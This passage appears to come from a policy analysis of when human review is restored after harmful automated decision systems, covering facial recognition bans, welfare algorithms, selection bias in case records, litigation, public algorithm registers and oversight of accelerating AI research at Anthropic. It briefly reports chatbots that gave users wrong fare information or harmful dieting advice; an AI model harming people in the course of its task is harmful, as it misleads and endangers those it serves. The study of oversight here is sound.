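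Virginia's ban was even shorter. From July 2021, local police couldn't use facial recognition unless the state legislature specifically authorised it, and in July 2022 a new law authorised it for a list of purposes. The law's supporters said that the technology helped to solve serious crimes and that safeguards would work better than a ban. The software must be at least 98% accurate in federal tests, and police can't use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. Officers therefore still have to find other evidence, which is arguably a more useful human check than the ban was.

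In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban facial recognition. In March 2024 its voters approved Proposition E, which lets police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before asking the city's elected supervisors to approve a policy for it. The mayor, London Breed, presented the measure as a way to help a short-staffed police force fight crime. It did not repeal the ban outright, but civil liberties groups warned that the new cameras and drones could include facial recognition.

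### PredPol becomes Geolitica

PredPol sold software that used past crime reports to predict where crimes would happen, so that police could send patrols there. The Los Angeles police stopped using it in April 2020. Activists had campaigned against it for years, but the police chief cited the pandemic's effect on the budget as the reason. PredPol stayed in business afterward.

In March 2021 PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and, as Johnson and colleagues describe, changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". Public records showed that it had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of them previously undisclosed. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's technology. Johnson and colleagues found that SoundThinking still maintained versions of the prediction software.

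The decision in Los Angeles bound only the Los Angeles police. Court rulings can have the same limit. When Arkansas lost in court over its home care algorithm, the state paid the whole settlement and the algorithm's developer paid nothing, so the developer could keep supplying it elsewhere.

### Article 22C in the United Kingdom

When Britain left the EU, it kept Article 22, including its exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. On 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D.

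Organisations can now make significant decisions by software alone on almost any legal ground for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In return, Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). The government said the change would help organisations to innovate while keeping people protected.

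British law has in effect moved from requiring human review before a decision to requiring it only on complaint. Suppose a letting agency's software rejects 1,000 applicants a year. Under the old rules, the agency would generally have needed a person to make those decisions unless an exception applied. Now the software can reject them all, as long as the agency explains this and has someone available to reconsider its decisions. If 1% of the applicants object, a person looks at 10 cases instead of 1,000.

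Article 22C's safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, which the new law defines as those with no meaningful human involvement. Huq points out that this excludes decisions AI materially influenced if a person was also meaningfully involved. The reasoning is that the person is already a safeguard. Someone who merely signs off the software's result shouldn't count as meaningfully involved. But the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had résumés to read and a free choice, and they still adopted the AI's bias. A job applicant rejected by a recruiter influenced in this way might have no right under Article 22C to ask for another person's opinion.

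Since the 1970s, courts have recognised that officials have a duty to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Huq sees this duty as a partial remedy for public bodies, and argues that an official who relies heavily on AI should have to ask whether the system is suitable and reliable. The duty is easy to meet, though, because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made.

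### Why rules weaken after a crisis

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, offered a general explanation for such retreats in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), an article about financial regulation. A few large banks have a lot to gain from weaker rules, so they lobby constantly, while millions of investors would each lose only a little, so they rarely organise. After a crash, investors are angry enough that politicians gain by passing strict laws. Then public attention moves on, but the lobbyists stay and win exemptions, delays and weaker enforcement until the next crash. Coffee called this pattern the "regulatory sine curve".

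Other law professors, such as Roberta Romano of Yale, think laws passed in a panic are often bad and should expire unless lawmakers renew them. Coffee replied that an expiry date would let the industry kill a good law once the public stopped paying attention.

The New York Stock Exchange repealed its collar on program trading long after the crash that prompted the rule. The late repeal fits Coffee's account best, but it also fits Romano's, since the rule had become outdated by then.

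The facial recognition bans fit Coffee's account less well. New Orleans and Virginia adopted theirs within a year of a Minneapolis police officer murdering George Floyd, when protests had put unusual pressure on politicians. Police departments opposed such limits throughout, as Coffee would expect of an organised interest. But the bans didn't fade away unnoticed. Voters became more worried about crime, and this second crisis led politicians to loosen the bans, while in San Francisco the voters did it themselves.

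Coffee's theory explains less about Article 22C or the delay to the EU's AI Act, because neither weakened a rule that a crisis had produced. Britain's old rule came from a European directive of 1995. Businesses that want fewer restrictions can evidently succeed without waiting for the public to forget a scandal. Australia removed the override from its aged care assessments little more than two years after the royal commission's report on Robodebt, before people had time to forget it. Public anger over Robodebt was about welfare debts, and it did little to protect people who needed home care.

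### A check that has lasted

Michigan's unemployment agency has had people review suspected fraud since August 2015. The state legislature then made this review harder to undo with a law that took effect in 2017. Under the law, the agency can't find someone guilty of fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee or agent must examine the facts and decide independently that the person acted intentionally.

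The pandemic gave the agency a strong reason to return to automation. Claims surged, and a consultant's report later estimated that the agency had paid about $8.5 billion to fraudsters. The agency kept its manual reviews anyway, although a similar crisis helped to end the ban in New Orleans.

Michigan's check may have survived because it was in a statute, so the agency could not drop it by rewriting a manual, which is how Australia's health department dropped its override. Wrongful findings had also become expensive, since the victims of MiDAS were already suing for damages. The law is not limited to one system, so it will also apply to any software that replaces MiDAS.

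## Are the recorded reversals a biased sample?

Michigan's restored check is easy to study because MiDAS led to lawsuits, a state review and years of news coverage. Hardly anyone outside an agency would hear that it had quietly put its caseworkers back after a call from a minister, or that its software was still cutting payments wrongly because nobody had sued. This selection bias, in which cases enter the record partly because of how they turned out, could make reversals look more common than they are and make the wrong conditions look important.

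### Two surveys of withdrawn systems

Redden and colleagues compiled their list of 61 paused or cancelled government systems mainly between February and September 2020, using experts' tips and keyword searches of news stories, government documents and websites. They acknowledge that the list may not be exhaustive. Of the 61 systems, 33 were in North America.

Of the cases, 32 concern policing and law, and half of those are decisions to stop using facial recognition. Another 12 concern welfare, mostly fraud detection; five concern child protection, four education and three immigration. Some of the 18 bans classed as coming before any use may have come after it, since the police could already have tried facial recognition through an outside supplier.

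The most common factor was the government's own doubt about whether a system worked, which played a part in 31 cases. Criticism or protest by civil society groups played a part in 26, critical reporting in 24 and legal action in 19. Many systems faced several of these. For example, nearly all of the 12 systems that an official review criticised had also been criticised in the press, so it's hard to say which had more influence.

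The figure for legal action includes nine city ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing, which leaves ten legal challenges. Eight of those succeeded, one was still pending, and in the other the agency dropped the system before a judge could review it. None had failed. But a failed challenge usually leaves the system running, and the list includes only cancelled systems, so this record doesn't show that courts always side with the victims.

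Johnson and colleagues avoided that problem by including systems that survived. They reviewed every incident posted before 2024 in three databases of algorithmic harm, consulted researchers and campaigners, and searched for cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose 40 campaigns that covered a range of fields and had enough public documents to build a timeline, and they stopped adding cases when new ones raised no further themes. They used a loose definition of abandonment. The 24 algorithms they counted as abandoned include PredPol, because some police departments gave it up, although others kept it.

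Choosing cases this way makes sense for studying how campaigns unfold, but it means 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate. It also leaves out Robodebt and MiDAS, two of the clearest reversals on record.

The survey's *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* lists who ran each system, which allows a rough comparison of public and private operators. Public bodies and their contractors ran 27 of the systems and abandoned 17, or 63%. Companies, a charity and a landlord ran or planned the other 13 and abandoned seven, or 54%. With so few cases, a gap of nine percentage points would mean little even in a random sample. The count also depends on borderline entries such as Detroit, where a city policy ended facial recognition on live video but the police kept using the technology to investigate violent crimes.

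The database attributes 15 of the 24 withdrawals to the owner's choice, but this count may understate the influence of regulators. For five of the 15, the database also lists a court, a new policy or an existing authority. A sixth is England's A-level grades, which ministers abandoned under threat of legal action. Whether a choice counts as free or forced depends on what researchers can learn about the owner's motives, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that owners also had reasons they never made public, such as pressure from shareholders.

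The database suggests that consumer products were stopped faster than other systems partly because nobody had to replace them. Four of the companies' and charities' systems were chatbots, on which nothing else depended. Their owners withdrew each of them from public use within a month of the first public criticism, although Meta kept one available to researchers. Five of the six systems that courts stopped stayed in use for more than a year after criticism began. A judge ruled against the sixth, facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, within a month, but the operator soon installed a new version that it said complied with the law.

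How quickly an organization withdraws an automated system is a poor guide to whether people get their old role back. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, dismissed its helpline staff in 2023 while it still offered a chatbot named Tessa. Users soon reported that Tessa gave harmful advice about dieting, and the charity took it down. The case counts as an abandonment of an automated system, but the helpline stayed closed.

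Neither survey measures the base rate, the share of all relevant systems, recorded or not, in which a reversal occurred. Redden and colleagues deliberately left out private systems and included only systems that governments had paused, cancelled or banned. Johnson and colleagues included cases with and without a reversal, but only where there had been a campaign and enough people had written about it.

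### Selection on the outcome

Political scientists have long debated studies that look only at successes. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, re-examined a popular explanation of why some developing countries had grown fast. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and noticed that all five governments tightly controlled workers during their years of rapid growth. Many concluded that weak or obedient unions helped an economy grow.

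Geddes scored each developing country from 1, where workers could organise and strike freely, to 4, where the state banned or controlled unions or where workers faced severe violence. She compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia but only 7% across the developing world, where countries that repressed workers more grew slightly more slowly, if anything. Researchers had overlooked the slow-growing countries, which had repressed their workers just as often.

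Geddes argued that researchers who study only the winners can't know whether the losers had the same traits. She did not claim to have refuted the theory, since some other factor could have hidden a real link.

The same problem makes it hard to tell how much the press contributed to ending automated systems. Critical reporting played a part in 24 of Redden and colleagues' 61 cases, or 39%. If 39% of comparable systems that survived also had bad press, reporting made no visible difference, but if only 5% did, it probably mattered a great deal. The 61 cases are consistent with both possibilities. Bad press also made a system easier to find, because the researchers' searches included news stories.

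The 16 surviving systems in Johnson and colleagues' study help somewhat, because they show that a well-publicised campaign can fail. But a system that got almost no coverage couldn't enter either group, so comparing the two groups can't show how much difference coverage makes.

*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, discusses why the problem should worry even researchers who don't want to generalise, such as a historian who only wants to explain Robodebt. For example, someone who knew only about England's A-level grades could easily credit the protests for the reversal, since ministers gave in four days after the results came out. But in Australia, a petition, an open letter from politicians and a Senate vote have not brought back the override in aged care assessments. Pressure may have been needed in England, but it can't be the whole explanation.

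Even if the recorded reversals are a biased sample, a single case can still provide evidence about what caused it. The Australian government confirmed that it had changed its Robodebt policy after receiving legal advice about the court challenges, which is good evidence that the lawsuits contributed to the change.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases from earlier sections, both failures and successes, on the five proposed conditions and on fallback capacity. Several entries are judgment calls, and "partly" covers a wide range of degrees.

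| Case | No competitor | Identifiable victims | Court case possible | Slow field | No foreign rival | Fallback capacity | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades, England | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Teachers' grades replaced the model's within four days |
| Welfare eligibility, Indiana | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Caseworkers returned after more than two years |
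| Robodebt, Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Staff again needed more evidence than an average, after more than three years |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Staff resumed fraud decisions after 22 months |
| Home care, Arkansas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Another algorithm replaced the first |
| Home care, Idaho | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Old budgets continue, but there is still no new system |
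| Aged care, Australia | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Assessors still have no override |
| Horizon, United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Victims won in 2019, but courts still presume that computers work |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | A court stopped the system |
| Share trading, United States | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Automatic limits, but no review of each order |
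| Driver suspensions, Uber | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Uber now provides human review |
| Claim refusals, American insurers | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Several states require individual review, with unknown results |
| Cruise, California | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Suspension, then safety drivers in tests |
| Waymo on freeways, California | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Freeway ban, with safety drivers in tests |

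A condition is necessary if a reversal can't happen without it, and sufficient if a reversal always follows from it. A single counterexample refutes a claim that a condition is necessary or sufficient, however the researcher found it, so even a badly biased sample can be useful for testing these claims.

An authority can stop a system without identifiable victims. California barred Waymo from the freeways when nobody had been hurt, and the Dutch court stopped SyRI though the system had not wrongly flagged any of the claimants. Cruise's suspension shows that the field doesn't have to be slow either. Even all five conditions together aren't sufficient, since Arkansas and Idaho had all five but the decision never went back to a person.

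Whether a public monopoly is necessary depends on the type of human check. Regulators have clearly used stop power against competing firms. But Uber is the only firm in the table that appears to have brought back prior review, and it may instead have added a check that its drivers never had. If so, every organisation in the table that clearly returned individual decisions to people was a public body or, in Indiana, a public body with a contractor.

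Fallback capacity seems the most likely necessary condition, but this is almost true by definition, because people can't resume a job that no one knows how to do. It is clearly not sufficient, since Australia's aged care assessors are trained and already visit applicants.

Most people who propose these conditions probably mean only that each one makes a reversal more likely, not that it is necessary or sufficient. Smoking, for example, causes most lung cancer but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Testing a claim about likelihood requires comparing rates, and the table has too few cases and too little variety to do that. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, or 64 if fallback capacity is added as a sixth. Robodebt, MiDAS, Arkansas and Idaho all have the same combination of the original five, but only two of them ended in a reversal, so something outside the five must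 explain the difference.

The conditions also tend to occur together. None of the public systems in the table had a foreign rival, and none worked nearly as fast as a trading program. If public systems are easier to reverse, the reason could be the lack of a competitor, the lack of a foreign rival or the slower pace. Separating these explanations would require cases such as a public system that makes decisions in milliseconds, or one that competes with another country. Military systems fit the second description, but there is no public record of an outside authority forcing a major power to restore a human check on one.

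### Which disputes reach a judge?

Court cases supply much of the evidence about automated systems, and the cases that reach a judge are not typical of all disputes. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, offered the classic explanation. A trial is expensive, so two sides that roughly agree on who would win can save money by settling. In their model, a case goes to trial only if:

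P − D > (C − S) ÷ J

Here P and D are the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the claimant will win. C is what a trial would cost the two sides together, S is what a settlement would cost them, and J is the amount at stake. If a trial costs €30,000, a settlement costs €10,000 and the claim is for €100,000, the right-hand side is 0.2, so the two sides go to trial only if the claimant's estimate is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

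Such a large disagreement is much more likely in a close case. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), illustrate this with two sides that each misjudge the facts slightly. A claimant who thinks the facts lie exactly on the legal borderline estimates a 50% chance of winning. A defendant who reads the facts as somewhat more favourable to the defence might put the claimant's chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. When the claim is weak, the same difference in how they read the facts gives estimates of about 2% and 0.1%, so they settle. They also settle when the claim is very strong.

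If this is right, the most blatantly unlawful automated decisions should rarely lead to a judgment, because the agency's lawyers can see they would lose. Priest and Klein's more famous prediction was that claimants would tend to win about half of the cases that go to trial. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for it, but conclude that a large body of evidence confirms the basic claim that tried cases aren't a random sample.

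*Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) offers some contrary evidence. It compared settlements with court awards in New York and found that their distributions and averages were very similar. This could mean that selection has little or no effect, but the article also shows that more general versions of the standard models, including Priest and Klein's, can produce the same pattern.

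Selection should be stronger for automated systems because the agency usually has far more at stake than the person suing it. Suppose a claimant disputes a debt of €3,000, and a defeat in court would cost the agency €3 million because it would undermine all the other debts that the software calculated the same way. Even if the agency thinks it has only a 5% chance of losing, its expected loss is €150,000, or 50 times what it would lose by cancelling the debt. Centrelink cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt and tried to end Deanna Amato's case the same way, and the Robodebt ruling exists only because Amato's lawyers carried on.

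Legal costs also keep some cases out of court. Johnson and colleagues report that the lawyers in the Idaho home care case put in 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts. At a hypothetical $300 an hour, one side's costs would be more than $640,000. No one could sensibly spend that to recover $20,000 of care for one person, but it was about 2% of the $30 million a year that blocking the cuts restored to everyone. So courts mainly hear challenges to systems that harmed enough people for their claims to be combined, or that attracted lawyers willing to work unpaid.

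### How far off could the record be?

A hypothetical example shows how badly the record can distort estimates of the base rate. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful systems. Public monopolies run 300 of them, and outside authorities restore a human check in 20% of those. Competing firms run the other 700, where the rate is 3%. Reversals make news, so researchers find 80% of them, but they find 5% of the systems that nobody reversed.

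| | Public | Competitive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful systems | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Reversals | 60 | 21 | 81 |
| No reversal | 240 | 679 | 919 |
| **True reversal rate** | **20%** | **3%** | **8.1%** |
| Reversals that researchers find | 48 | 17 | 65 |
| Other systems that researchers find | 12 | 34 | 46 |
| **Rate among systems they find** | **80%** | **33%** | **59%** |

Societies take back control from a harmful system about one time in twelve, but a researcher who trusted the record would think they usually do. The 59% result is very close to the 24 out of 40 in Johnson and colleagues' study. The match is a coincidence, but the result shows that most recorded campaigns can succeed even when most harmful systems are never reversed.

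The distortion is easy to correct if one knows its size. The odds of a reversal are the number of reversals divided by the number of other systems. Researchers in the example are 16 times as likely to find a reversal as a failure (80% ÷ 5%), so the odds in their record are 16 times too high. The recorded odds are 65 ÷ 46, or about 1.41, and dividing by 16 gives 0.088, which is a rate of 8.1%. But nobody knows whether the actual ratio is 16, 3 or 100. If researchers found 20% of the failures instead of 5%, reversals would make up only 26% of their record at the same true rate.

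This kind of bias can distort comparisons between public and competitive systems less than it distorts the overall rate. The true odds are 60 ÷ 240 = 0.25 for public systems and 21 ÷ 679 = 0.031 for competitive ones, a ratio of about eight. In the record, the odds are 48 ÷ 12 = 4 and 17 ÷ 34 = 0.5, again a ratio of eight. Medical researchers use the same arithmetic to compare patients who have a rare disease with people who don't, without knowing how common the disease is.

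However, this works only if researchers are as good at finding reversals, relative to failures, in firms as they are in public bodies. That is doubtful, because firms have more ways to keep a reversal quiet.

### Quiet corrections and systems that never launched

Some owners fix a system before outsiders know anything was wrong with it. Amazon gave up its experimental hiring tool in 2017, and according to the case database, the public discovered it only afterwards. Amazon says it never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so this wasn't a reversal, but it shows how easily a large company can change its mind without the public noticing. Uber had stopped suspending drivers automatically before the Dutch authority announced its fine. If the authority had dropped the case, few people would know about the change.

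Critics can also settle a complaint in private. Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked worse for people with darker skin. After a user's post about this spread widely, a Zoom executive spoke to the user, who came away convinced that the company was serious about the problem. Johnson and colleagues point out that the public could not know what Zoom had promised. Confidential settlements and arbitration also hide corrections. Public bodies find it harder to keep corrections private, because journalists can request their documents and legislators can question their ministers.

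Suppose firms restored human checks in another 105 of the 700 competitive systems after private warnings from regulators. The true reversal rate for competitive systems would then be 18%, close to the 20% for public systems. But if researchers found only 5% of these quiet reversals, the recorded rate for competitive systems would rise only from 33% to 43%, while the recorded rate for public systems would remain 80%. Researchers would conclude that competition makes reversals much harder, even though it makes hardly any difference in this example.

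There is no good evidence that quiet reversals are this common. A firm facing strong competition has a reason to restore as little as it can, and Cigna's 1.2-second reviews show that a check can look intact from outside and may still be worthless. But quiet reversals haven't been shown to be rare either, so the shortage of recorded reversals in competitive markets is weaker evidence for the displacement argument than it first appears.

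The record also omits systems that were stopped before launch, because stopping them isn't a reversal. Yet it can prevent the same harm at a much lower cost. Missouri planned to use an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care, and it published the plan for comment beforehand. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate the effects. They found logical errors and projected severe cuts for a large group of people, and the state dropped the plan. Arkansas discovered similar problems with its own home care algorithm only after it had cut people's hours.

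Researchers know about Missouri because the state asked for comments. They can't count the officials who read about Arkansas and decided not to buy such software. Such successes leave even fewer records than unpublicized corrections, so a study that counts only reversals will understate how well societies keep control of automation.

Undiscovered harm biases the sample in the other direction. Pittsburgh's police used a predictive policing system for more than a year before the public learned that it existed. If other systems cause harm that nobody ever traces to them, they are also harmful systems without a reversal, and the true reversal rate is lower than any survey could show.

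### Could public registers supply the missing cases?

To measure a base rate, researchers need a list of systems compiled without regard to how they turned out. Redden and colleagues recommended that every level of government publish a register of its algorithms, and several governments now do so. The registers have grown quickly but are far from complete.

In November 2021, the United Kingdom introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a public body's algorithms. It became mandatory in 2025 for central government departments and many of their associated public bodies. By spring 2026 the government had published 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Departments had met a target to publish a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025, but the target did not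 cover their associated bodies.

The Dutch national Algorithm Register had 1,424 entries in spring 2026, about 11 times as many as the UK's register, though the Netherlands has roughly a quarter of the UK's population. The gap mostly reflects what the registers cover, since the Dutch one also includes municipalities and simple rule-based tools. Dutch entries have a field for whether a system is in use, which could help researchers find systems that agencies have stopped using.

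The Dutch register had 675 entries on 1 January 2025, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Members had complained about slow progress, and departments promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. Much of the growth since then probably consists of older systems that agencies had not yet listed. The register is therefore an unreliable denominator for a reversal rate. Ten known reversals would have been 1.5% of entries in January 2025 and 0.7% in spring 2026, even if the government had not installed or reversed any systems in between.

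Another letter to the Tweede Kamer gives a rare indication of how many algorithms are missing from the register. The agency that handles business subsidies and permits searched its offices and identified 38 algorithms. It published nine of them, which brought its total in the register to 13. Some of the rest may have been too minor to need an entry, but outsiders can't check.

Since February 2025, Australia has instead required government agencies to publish a statement about how they use AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that, a year later, many of the statements were hard to locate or contained little useful information. Such general statements wouldn't be much use as a denominator anyway, because one can't count individual systems from them.

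Even a perfect register would yield few reversals. Suppose 10% of the 1,424 Dutch entries cause serious harm and the true reversal rate among those is 8.1%, as in the example above. Someone who investigated every entry would find about 142 harmful systems and 11 or 12 reversals. That is enough to estimate a rough base rate, but far too few to separate the effects of six conditions. Researchers would have to combine the registers of several countries and find out whether a person used to make the decision in each entry, which often means asking the staff.

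Incident databases come closer to the right population because they list systems that have reportedly caused harm. Johnson and colleagues searched three, including the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which both cover private companies and systems that are still running. But these two depend heavily on news reports, and American and European cases dominated Johnson and colleagues' first set of cases. A reversal rate calculated from these databases would therefore apply to harms that reached the news, and is probably higher than the rate for harms in general.

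The overlap between two databases could give a rough idea of how many harmful systems they miss. Suppose one lists 200 harmful systems, another lists 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database then contains 30% of the first one's entries. If it also contains 30% of all harmful systems, its 150 entries imply a total of 500, of which the two databases together list 290. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that the two lists are independent, but databases that draw on the same newspapers overlap more than they would by chance, so the real total would be higher than 500.

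Private systems remain the largest gap. The British and Dutch registers cover only government. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems that will include those sold by private companies, but of the organisations that use these systems, only public authorities and those acting for them have to register. A bank that buys software to refuse loans won't have to register, nor will an employer that buys software to reject job applicants.

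## Do the same conditions hold for AI deployed in competition?

The firms that registers leave out mostly compete with each other, as do the companies that build the most capable AI models. Researchers therefore know least about the systems for which the displacement argument predicts the fewest reversals. According to that argument, companies that drop human checks push aside rivals that keep them. Many newer systems are AI agents, programs that use a large AI model to carry out long tasks by themselves, such as settling a complaint or writing and testing software.

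The table applies the five conditions and fallback capacity to three kinds of deployment. The entries are judgment calls.

| Condition | Agents in ordinary firms | Research in leading AI laboratories | Military and intelligence use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competitor | Absent | Absent | Absent between states |
| Identifiable victims | Present for direct harms | Mostly absent | Unknown, because of secrecy |
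| Court case possible | Present, with limits | Unknown | Mostly absent |
| Slow field | Partly present | Absent | Absent in combat, partly present in planning |
| No foreign rival | Present where customers are local | Absent | Absent |
| Fallback capacity | Present, but shrinking in places | Unknown | Unknown |

### Agents in ordinary firms

Suppose an online furniture shop uses ten AI agents to answer complaints, issue refunds and reorder stock. Adding staff to check the agents would raise its costs above its competitors', unless a rule required them all to do so. Foreign competition matters little if the rule also covers foreign shops that sell to the same customers, but it matters more for work the shop could move abroad.

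A customer who is wrongly refused a refund by a shop's AI agent knows about the loss and can sue, but hardly anyone would notice if the shop's agents raised every price by 1%. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. But much like the early tribunal rulings on Robodebt, the decision settled one passenger's claim and did not require a person to check the chatbot's answers.

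People can still review the most important actions before agents take them, provided somebody can list those actions in advance. If each of the shop's ten agents takes 60 actions an hour, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check only 120 of the 600, so the shop would need five reviewers to check them all. It could instead require approval only for refunds above €500 and orders from new suppliers. If those make up 2% of actions, one reviewer would have 12 to check an hour, with five minutes for each.

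### Can people still take the work back?

A competing firm may bring people back without a regulator's involvement if quality falls without them. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Its total workforce shrank from about 5,500 to about 3,400 in two years. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. This was not a regulatory reversal, since no regulator was involved.

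Commonwealth Bank of Australia came closer to a reversal. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced call numbers. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August, before any ruling, the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. They answered calls rather than checking the bot's decisions, so keeping them did not necessarily restore a human check. The cuts were also easy to undo because most of the staff were still there.

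Restoring human checks is harder when staff stay in their jobs but lose practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. The doctors were experienced, and the change took only months. But the study didn't assign patients at random, and the doctors' workload also rose, which may explain part of the drop.

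People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, both working with the AI company Anthropic, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand, and they weren't significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. A short quiz doesn't measure what people would have learned in a year.

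Firms may also hire fewer beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found from American payroll records that by July 2025 employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers held up. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may have contributed to the fall. If AI is a major cause, fallback capacity could seem adequate for years while experienced staff are still there to check the machine, then decline as they retire.

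None of this shows that an ordinary firm could no longer comply with an order to restore a human check. The risk of being unable to comply is greatest in skilled work, because training a doctor or a senior programmer takes years, while customer service staff can be trained in weeks.

### How fast are the laboratories moving?

AI research is a harder case because the AI systems that need checking also speed up the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

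METR's main index of Anthropic's models, which combines scores on many tests, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

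Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace takes much more than doubling the researchers' productivity. She works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment.

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
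2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. The easiest ideas go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour each month. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that the company's internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain, and self-reported speedups are often too high. But if the true speedup is about tenfold, a laboratory that stopped using AI for research would need about ten years of labour to match one year of its current work. That is a far greater burden than hiring reviewers would be for a furniture shop.

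When a field moves faster, outside oversight in effect arrives later. If progress doubled in speed, a four-year court case would span eight years of progress at the old rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a smaller example of the problem. It concerns the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and came out 16 weeks later. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

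### What outsiders can find out

Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at double the usual rate of progress, when automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If a normal year makes training 9 times as effective, for example by tripling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, a year at double the rate makes it 81 times as effective.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones (Zinner, 2026,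 *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

METR saw the private report only because Anthropic agreed to show it. Anthropic also had the right to remove anything confidential from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is sensible, since publishing a faster method would speed up everyone. But competition then weakens oversight even when a firm cooperates, because regulators and rivals would most want the same evidence. A regulator with legal powers could read that evidence in confidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

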